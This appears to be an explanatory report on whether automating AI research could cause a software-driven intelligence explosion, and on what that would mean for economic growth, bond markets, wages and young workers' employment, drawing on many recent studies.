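In their example of a tenfold speed-up, Chan and colleagues set λ, the effect of adding research labour, at 1.40. Ord notes that the standard model assumes λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then r is 0.8 and each doubling in software quality takes about 15 percent longer than the last, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes nearly 14 months.

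| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 75 months |
| 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 46% longer | 280 months |

The bottom row applies a correction that Ho and Whitfill propose for a fixed stock of chips to Chan and colleagues' values. The correction uses a standard economic formula in which computing power contributes two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises total effort by only 26 percent, which cuts r to a third of its original value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the r of 2.0 falls to about 0.7.

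If the correction is right, the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would take more than 23 years instead of 17 months. But the two-thirds weight is a guess based on how companies divide their spending today, which is weak evidence of how research would work with a thousand times as many researchers.

A loop that fades could still begin with a large jump. The table assumes that research starts at today's pace on the day of full automation. If millions of new AI researchers immediately made research ten times as fast, each total in the last column would be a tenth as long, and nine doublings would take about seven and a half months even with an r of 0.8. Years of progress would fit into months, even though the pace would keep falling. Ho and Whitfill caution that r mainly describes the long run. A shortage of chips would limit the initial jump as well.

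### Whether more researchers need more chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how well labour can replace computing power. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, from changes in the price of computing power relative to researchers' pay. When chips get cheaper, a company buys many more of them per researcher if it can easily substitute chips for researchers, but hardly changes its mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

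Their baseline version treats all research compute alike and finds that labour and computing power are strong substitutes. If so, enough AI researchers could keep the acceleration going without more chips. Their second version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. It estimates σ at about zero, which means extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. In that case, Ho and Whitfill explain, the argument for a software-driven explosion fails no matter how high r is.

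To see why the answers differ, suppose a company keeps the same staff while its computing power for research and the size of its largest training run both grow tenfold. In the baseline version, this is a big shift towards chips, because the staff have ten times as much computing power to work with. In the second version, it is no shift, because they can run only as many full-sized experiments as before.

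As Chan and colleagues point out, more efficient algorithms do not solve the problem in the second version, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. The company uses the savings to train a more capable model, and its experiments have to grow with it.

Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on research compute and wages, so their study can't establish which version is closer to the truth. Some evidence suggests that experiments can be small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. If every experiment had to be as large as a final run, the company could have run only about nine for each final run. It almost certainly ran many more, so most must have been much smaller. But the estimate doesn't show whether even small experiments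 have to grow as models do.

A σ below 1 would not necessarily rule out a very large speed-up. One calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a value equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. It finds that, with today's chips, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour makes up half of research costs, the weak-link formula gives a similar ceiling for that σ, but only a doubling of the pace for a σ of 0.5. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of σ.

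### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Chips also matter because some of the best algorithms work well only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of computing power developers used in 2017.

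Other improvements, such as the choice of optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training), helped about equally at every scale. So the problem affects only some algorithms, but these include the transformer, one of the most important advances of the period.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms A and the computing power for training T:

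C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the developer then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400. If capability worked this way, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms and have to wait for enough chips to use them.

Researchers may have found algorithms that help large models most because companies kept building larger ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Small-scale training can probably still be improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 700-fold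 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of the ideas behind those gains may have come from work on much larger models.

### Data and training time

Better data may account for much of what looks like better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering poor text out of the training data seems to produce a one-time gain. But AI systems may be able to help design new tasks for models to practise on, so this source of progress could continue. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would look less likely if most software gains turned out to come from better data.

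The fastest forecasts also leave too little time for long training runs. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, much less than a three-month training run, so most of the gains would have to come from far shorter runs or from improving finished models.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why a larger workforce can't overcome this limit by itself. His model has a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. If the number is 1.5, each small improvement leads to another one and a half times as large, after allowing for research getting harder. The second improvement arrives only after a full development cycle. With a three-month cycle, gains could grow at most about fivefold (1.5⁴) in a year, no matter how many researchers worked on them.

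If the reproduction number falls below 1, the gains shrink from one cycle to the next. Burtsev expects this to happen as researchers use up the opportunities within a particular approach to AI, although a major discovery could open up new ones.

### Growth spurts

The loop may also be strong enough to sustain itself for a while and then weaken because AI has improved only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, the overall efficiency of training, A, depends on two components with efficiencies A₁ and A₂:

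1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a training run needs 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two components, and AI can improve only the second. When AI doubles that component's efficiency, the run needs 75 units, so overall efficiency rises by a third. The next doubling cuts the total to 62.5 units and raises overall efficiency by 20 percent, and the one after that raises it by 11 percent. The total can never fall below 50 units, because the first component still needs that many.

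The spurt would end soon after the first doubling unless AI also learned to improve the first component, but someone who measured the loop only during that doubling might conclude that it could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely.

Improvements that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model create a second feedback loop, because they let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. This loop adds to the main one, so the two together could cross the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even if neither could alone. The second loop looks weak for now. In METR's NanoGPT tests, agents mostly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, so running more of the same agents would probably have added little.

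### What kind of growth would follow

If the loop did sustain itself, the form of the acceleration would depend on how strongly each gain in capability sped up the next. Ord compares several possibilities. In the table, A stands for capability.

| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Growth in capability | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | Linear | No |
| √A | Quadratic | No |
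| A | Exponential | No |
| A × log A | Double exponential | No |
| A² | Hyperbolic | Yes |

Ord suggests that double exponential growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, because they could build on one another's work. He admits that this case is narrow and that a modest amount of duplicated work could prevent it.

The table assumes that capability improves continuously, whereas real AI systems improve in rounds. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. It rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. For capability to become infinite by a particular date, a developer would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero.

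Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after the sixth, and growth from then on is exponential, though still very fast, with the speed doubling every month.

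Ord finds something like this plausible for AI. Growth would speed up while automation shortened each round, then continue at a fast but constant rate once the rounds could get no shorter. It would level off as AI approached some limit. The middle stage could still be dangerous. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

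This makes an explosion hard to recognise from early data. Monthly growth that rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, for example, could keep rising in the same way forever without becoming infinite, even though it might seem to be heading there. The measure matters too, because METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new examples.

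### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics, and would now learn more from experiments. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they suggest randomly varying researchers' computing budgets. If teams with a tenth of the usual budget did almost as well as the others, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop the acceleration.

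Another experiment would take algorithms that did well in small training runs and test them in larger ones. If the best algorithms at small scale were usually also the best at large scale, companies would not need to run ever larger experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's baseline version would look more realistic. Most of this work would be fairly cheap, but the last step requires a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues also want algorithmic efficiency measured at several scales, which would show how much of the recent progress would have been possible without more chips.

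A researcher could separate the effect of data from that of algorithms by training an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data. Published papers rarely allow this comparison because researchers usually change several things at once.

A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments would reveal much beyond what existing machine learning research already covers. The commenter would rather study what stops AI from doing the whole research job, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning continuously. Studying these obstacles would help predict when full automation might arrive, but it would not show whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards, which is what r measures.

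Ord wants developers to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for main training runs and the later training on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, the acceleration would probably level off.

Researchers who measure only one company could still miss a loop that runs through the whole industry. In Burtsev's model, improvements can spread between companies through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. To detect this, researchers would have to follow improvements at several companies over several generations of models, recording how much each improvement helped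 later research and how much harder the next one was to find.

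## How far faster AI research would raise economic growth

Faster AI research raises economic growth only if it produces AI systems that are better at work people pay for and firms use them. Software developers already write far more code with AI's help, but most firms report no effect on their productivity. The models that predict explosive growth assume that AI also speeds up research outside software, or that machines take over most work, including physical work.

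### Narrow and broad capabilities

The software feedback loop depends on narrow capabilities, the skills useful for improving AI. Algorithms can therefore improve faster and faster while the broad capabilities that firms would pay for keep growing at the same rate.

The effect on economic growth depends on the pass-through, which is how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to broad capabilities. If efficiency grows by 10 percent a month and each 1 percent gain adds 0.5 percent to broad capabilities, those capabilities grow by about 5 percent a month. If automation doubles efficiency growth to 20 percent a month but the pass-through falls to 0.2 percent, broad capabilities grow by only about 4 percent a month.

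The pass-through could fall because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Larger models might soon surpass people at improving algorithms but lack the data to surpass them at practical work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine solutions to old puzzles in mathematics, and advances in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, alongside slow progress in messier fields.

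They also call this clean division a strong simplification. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any job.

### When one sector becomes free

Suppose an economy spends $100, including $2 on a service that AI then makes free. The workers and equipment that used to provide it move to other industries, which expand from $98 worth of production to $100 worth. If people still want everything else in about the same proportions, output rises by 2/98, or about 2 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Further improvements in the AI add nothing, because the service is already free.

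For smaller changes, economists use a similar rule called Hulten's theorem. It multiplies the productivity gain in an activity by the activity's share of spending, so a 20 percent gain in something that takes 5 percent of spending is worth 1 percent to the whole economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity, or about 16 percent over a decade. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

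For an economy in which machines do most of the work, Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling on research is a better guide than Hulten's theorem, which fits that case poorly. The formula applies to a whole economy if *a* is the share of all costs that goes on tasks machines make free, and if the labour and equipment released can move to the remaining tasks. The table compares an economy that needs everything in fixed proportions (a σ of 0) with one where more of one task can partly make up for less of another.

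| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ is 0 | Output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

To reach the growth in the bottom row of the table, machines would have to do physical work, such as building, cooking, nursing and carrying, as well as writing. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

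80,000 Hours explains that physical work matters so much because a country that doubles its factories but not its workforce gets much less than double the output. If it can also double its workforce by building robots, output doubles, and the country can use the extra output to double everything again. In a model by Epoch AI, a general-purpose robot that was about as capable as a human worker and cost less than $10,000 would make the economy grow by 30 percent a year, doubling in under three years. 80,000 Hours expects that without robots, the gains from more digital workers will run out once everyone has, say, a hundred experts checking every small decision, because another chip would then earn less than it cost to make.

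### Growth that pays for more research

The $100 economy leaves out the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and produces more data for the next AI systems.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds this loop to a network of research sectors that help one another, as chips and software do. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as:

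ρ(M) > 1

M is a grid of numbers with a row and a column for each thing that accumulates, such as software quality, chips and data. Each number shows how much faster one of these improves when another is 1 percent better. The grid's dominant eigenvalue, ρ(M), measures the combined strength of all the direct and indirect effects.

Suppose that when software gets 1 percent better, software improves 0.8 percent faster and chips improve 0.4 percent faster. When chips get 1 percent better, chips improve 0.5 percent faster and software improves 0.3 percent faster. A sector that gets 1 percent better has to improve 1 percent faster just to keep the same growth rate, so neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone. Together they could, because their combined ρ(M) is about 1.03, just above the threshold of 1.

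In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, a date at which quantities in the model become infinite. So little automation outside software can have this effect because each discovery speeds up later ones and the extra output funds more research. The result therefore depends on how strongly the sectors actually reinforce one another, and there is little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise output.

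A rough calculation shows how strong the economic loop would have to be today. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops have to add up to more than 1. Their estimate that each ECI point makes research 9 percent more productive gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops have to supply 0.4. Let x be the rise in output from each ECI point. If spending on chips grows in line with output, and chips take two-thirds of the research budget, then, leaving data aside:

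x × 6.5 × (1 + 0.67) > 0.4, so x > about 0.04

The 1 stands for chips used in training and the 0.67 for chips used in research. Each ECI point would have to raise output by about 4 percent. If output means GDP, then GDP would have had to grow by more than 80 percent over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and nothing like this has happened.

Output in this model can also mean a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. 80,000 Hours puts revenue growth at four- to fivefold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for the companies' computing power. If a developer's revenue triples while its models gain 16 points, each point corresponds to a rise of about 7 percent. But better models are only one reason for higher sales. Developers also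 fund most of their spending with investors' money, so for now the loop from better AI to more chips depends more on investors' expectations than on revenue from customers.

AI developers' revenue can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows slowly. If they earned 0.1 percent of world output, four more years of tripling would take them to 8 percent, and six years would take them to 73 percent. Before then, either the whole economy would have to grow much faster or revenue growth would have to slow. Local opposition could also limit investment sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

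### What firms and programmers have produced so far

From November 2025 to January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, 89 percent of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent.

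A gain of about half a percentage point a year would be a sizeable improvement after a long period of weak productivity growth, but it would be far from explosive growth. The survey also leaves out companies that don't exist yet, which might use AI much better than established ones.

Many firms that use AI may use it very little. The executives themselves averaged an hour and a half a week. Estimates of adoption also differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because surveys ask different questions. McKinsey found that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of businesses used it that December. The Census figure was 5 percent in February 2024, and this rise within one survey is more informative than either survey's 2025 figure.

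Software is the best place to look for an early effect, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

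| What they measured | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review changes and manage releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This is lower than the σ of 0.5 for a typical research field, so people would be a tighter bottleneck in software development.

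Software has economic value only if somebody uses it. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be doing more good.

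Another study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' online contributions by only 3.6 percent. The two studies measure different things, but in both, AI's share of the activity is much larger than the gain in output.

GDP may miss some of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. Judging by the answers, the chatbots are worth considerably more to users than the companies earn from them. Users benefit from the difference, but the companies don't receive it as revenue they could spend on chips.

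### The test from long-term interest rates

If investors expected AI to transform the economy, bond prices might change years before output did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *AGI and the EMH* that such investors would demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, or if they expect AI to kill them.

Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that, within 30 years, AI will either kill them or make them so rich that another $100 hardly matters. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is then worth about a fifth less to them, so its annual yield has to be about 0.75 percentage points higher. At a 50 percent chance, the yield has to be about 2.3 points higher.

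Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong about it. But low rates are much better evidence against a 50 percent chance of transformative AI than against a 10 percent chance. A 10 percent chance would raise real rates by only about 0.35 percentage points, and other forces can easily hide a change of that size. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve officials disagree about what is moving long-run real rates. One governor argued that fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing them down strongly.

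Researchers can avoid some of this noise by looking at the days around the release of a new AI model. Andrews and Farboodi's *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major releases in 2023 and 2024, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Their follow-up, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covered 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. It found that yields stayed lower for weeks, and that they fell mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, judged by a crowdsourced forecast.

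The theory predicts that such news raises yields, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall a puzzle. Lower expected inflation can't fully explain it, because yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Investors may be saving more because AI makes their future incomes less certain.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that investors expect growth to improve the government's finances. It calculates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If markets fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, but if the fiscal explanation is right, even a very modest boost to growth could account for the fall in yields. Bond yields therefore suggest that investors care about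 AI progress, but they don't show how much growth investors expect.

### Where an effect would show first

National productivity statistics would probably be slow to show an effect, since software is only a small part of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues want data that link AI use on particular tasks to the output of a firm or sector, but such data are scarce. The earliest sign would probably be a rise in people's total use of newly released software. Researchers can already track this through app ratings and downloads, and total use rises only when AI-assisted work reaches users who want it. If total use started to grow as fast as the number of new releases, and releases started to grow as fast as the amount of code, the gains would be getting past the human bottlenecks in software, the industry that adopted AI first.

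## Jobs, wages and the division of income

The steps that still need people limit software output, but they also protect programmers' pay. When AI writes code almost for free, a company gains more from each person who can review and release it. Automation therefore displaces workers from some tasks and raises the value of the tasks they still do. Pay can keep rising while enough of those tasks remain, but it falls once displaced workers compete for too few of them.

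### From rising wages to a collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when wages stop rising. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. They assume that work consists of many small tasks that take different amounts of computing to automate. People can do all of them. Machines can do those that need less than a certain amount of computing, and this limit rises over time. In the tasks machines can do, a unit of capital (machines, buildings and chips) does as much as a unit of labour.

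Suppose there is one unit of labour, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with a σ of 0.5. If *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital, their equations simplify to:

output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = (output × (1 − a))²

The table shows the results with capital fixed at 10 units. The formulas stop applying once machines can do about 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, people work alongside machines on the same tasks, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

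| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, then falls while output is still growing. Investment can delay the fall, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. With 20 units of capital instead of 10, the wage at 80 percent automation would be 7.7 instead of 3.7. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

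They simulate four versions of the race, starting from an economy in which machines can do 61 percent of tasks and labour earns 66 percent of income.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
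| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's chosen values, if the wage collapses, it falls to a little over a third of its starting level. Output grows by 18 percent a year in the long run in both AGI scenarios. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody knows how many human tasks will be hard to automate.

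### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI will arrive and that, with enough computing power, it can do any valuable work, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes between bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which is valuable but doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow.

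Restrepo proves that such an economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. If AI can do everything a worker does, the worker still earns a wage, because employing a person frees computing power for other uses:

wage = value of a unit of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, because otherwise replacing them would be worthwhile. Output grows with the supply of computing power, but the computing power needed to replace a person stays fixed, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

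Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips has recently done, computers would match the brains in nine to ten years. Ten years after that, they would perform more than 100,000 times as many operations as the brains. Work may need far less computing than a whole brain performs, in which case labour's share would shrink sooner.

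The two models give the same result for labour's share of income but seem to differ on wages. Korinek and Suh predict that wages collapse under full automation, while Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point for the comparison. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that uses no computing power at all. In the table of wages above, full automation likewise leaves the wage at 1.0, no lower than with no automation. But workers who had been earning 4.7 would see their wages collapse. Restrepo's result also applies to workers as a group, so some can lose even if the total rises.

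Restrepo's guarantee fails if the zone without AI must compete with the rest of the economy for something in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Suh find that if 10 percent of income goes to the owners of a fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Restrepo thinks AI would limit this problem by helping expand the supply of land and energy.

Automated research could raise wages again in both models. It makes the whole economy more productive, so the computing power a worker saves can produce more goods. In Restrepo's equations, if computing power grows by 20 percent a year and a doubling of technology makes further progress half as fast, wages eventually grow by 20 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Workers would get rapidly richer, but their share of income would keep shrinking because output would grow faster than wages.

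### A falling ceiling on pay

Suppose an AI system can produce the same report as a person, using $50 of computing for each hour the person would take. On cost alone, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than $50 an hour. If the computing cost falls tenfold a year, that limit drops to $5 an hour after one year and 50 cents after two. A tenfold fall is near the slow end of the range that Chan and colleagues report for yearly declines in language model prices.

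The ceiling depends on both the price of chips and how efficiently AI uses them. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run but does knowledge work worth $20 to $200 an hour. Companies would bid up the price of such chips. If better software cut the computing needed for the report to a tenth while the price of computing rose tenfold, the ceiling would stay at $50.

A shortage of chips delays the effects of automation on workers. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh treat computing power as useful only for newly automated tasks. At first, chips earn very high returns, and each additional chip lowers wages. Once people have left those tasks, further chips raise wages in the remaining work. The high returns on chips disappear as supply catches up with demand.

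Pay also might not fall in jobs where the law requires a person or customers insist on one. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough such jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing, even if machines could do everything. But people might stop insisting on a human judge if AI judges proved much fairer, or might become unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

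Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth an unlimited amount. He asks whether a parent would turn down far better medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. He expects hospitality and live performance to offer stable work but not rising pay. The disagreement is partly about whether any amount of computing could make customers accept a machine. Even if they never did, pay in these jobs could fall as displaced workers applied for them, unless demand grew or a rule limited who could enter them.

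Some workers would probably gain at first. 80,000 Hours expects early automation to cause a boom in wages for tasks that AI can't yet do, including many manual jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can perform. As machines advance, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. This division might not be visible in the average wage for years.

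### What speed adds

Faster automation can turn rising wages into falling ones, even if machines never learn every task. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9 percent a year. If it shrinks by 15 percent a year, investment can't keep up and wages grow by only 6 percent. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages collapse.

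Retraining also works less well when the ceiling on pay in the new occupation is falling. If it falls tenfold a year, someone who starts a two-year course when the ceiling is $50 finishes when it is 50 cents. Korinek and Suh add that workers who have invested the most in their skills lose the most when a machine can do the same work.

Whether wages fall gradually depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, a shortage of computing power makes the transition smooth, because firms replace people only as chips become available. If firms have plenty of chips and are waiting for better algorithms, a discovery can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once. A software-driven intelligence explosion could have either effect, because the fixed stock of chips would slow the replacement of workers, but better software would reduce the computing needed to replace each one.

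Households and governments also make commitments that assume steady wages. A family may take out a 30-year mortgage based on two salaries, and many public pension schemes pay today's pensioners from today's wages. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 15 percent. If labour's share of income falls from 66 to 33 percent, tax revenue falls from about 25 to 20 percent of national income. The government would still collect more money if output had doubled, but if output had hardly grown, it would have to find new revenue just as more people needed help.

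Chan and colleagues list labour disruption among the risks that an intelligence explosion could bring forward. If an occupation declined over twenty years, many workers could retire from it and young people could avoid it, but if it declined over two years, most of the adjustment would fall on people already in the job.

### The evidence on young workers

Payroll records up to mid-2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI, but employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at American firms that use ADP for payroll. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

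Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign of an effect on base pay. Judging by Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, the gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to take over tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work. Young workers have also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which AI can learn more easily than knowledge people gain through experience.

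Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. In a companion post, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

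Remote work could be the cause instead, because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work together, the effect of remote work on early-career hiring remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

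The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. A working paper by Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations.

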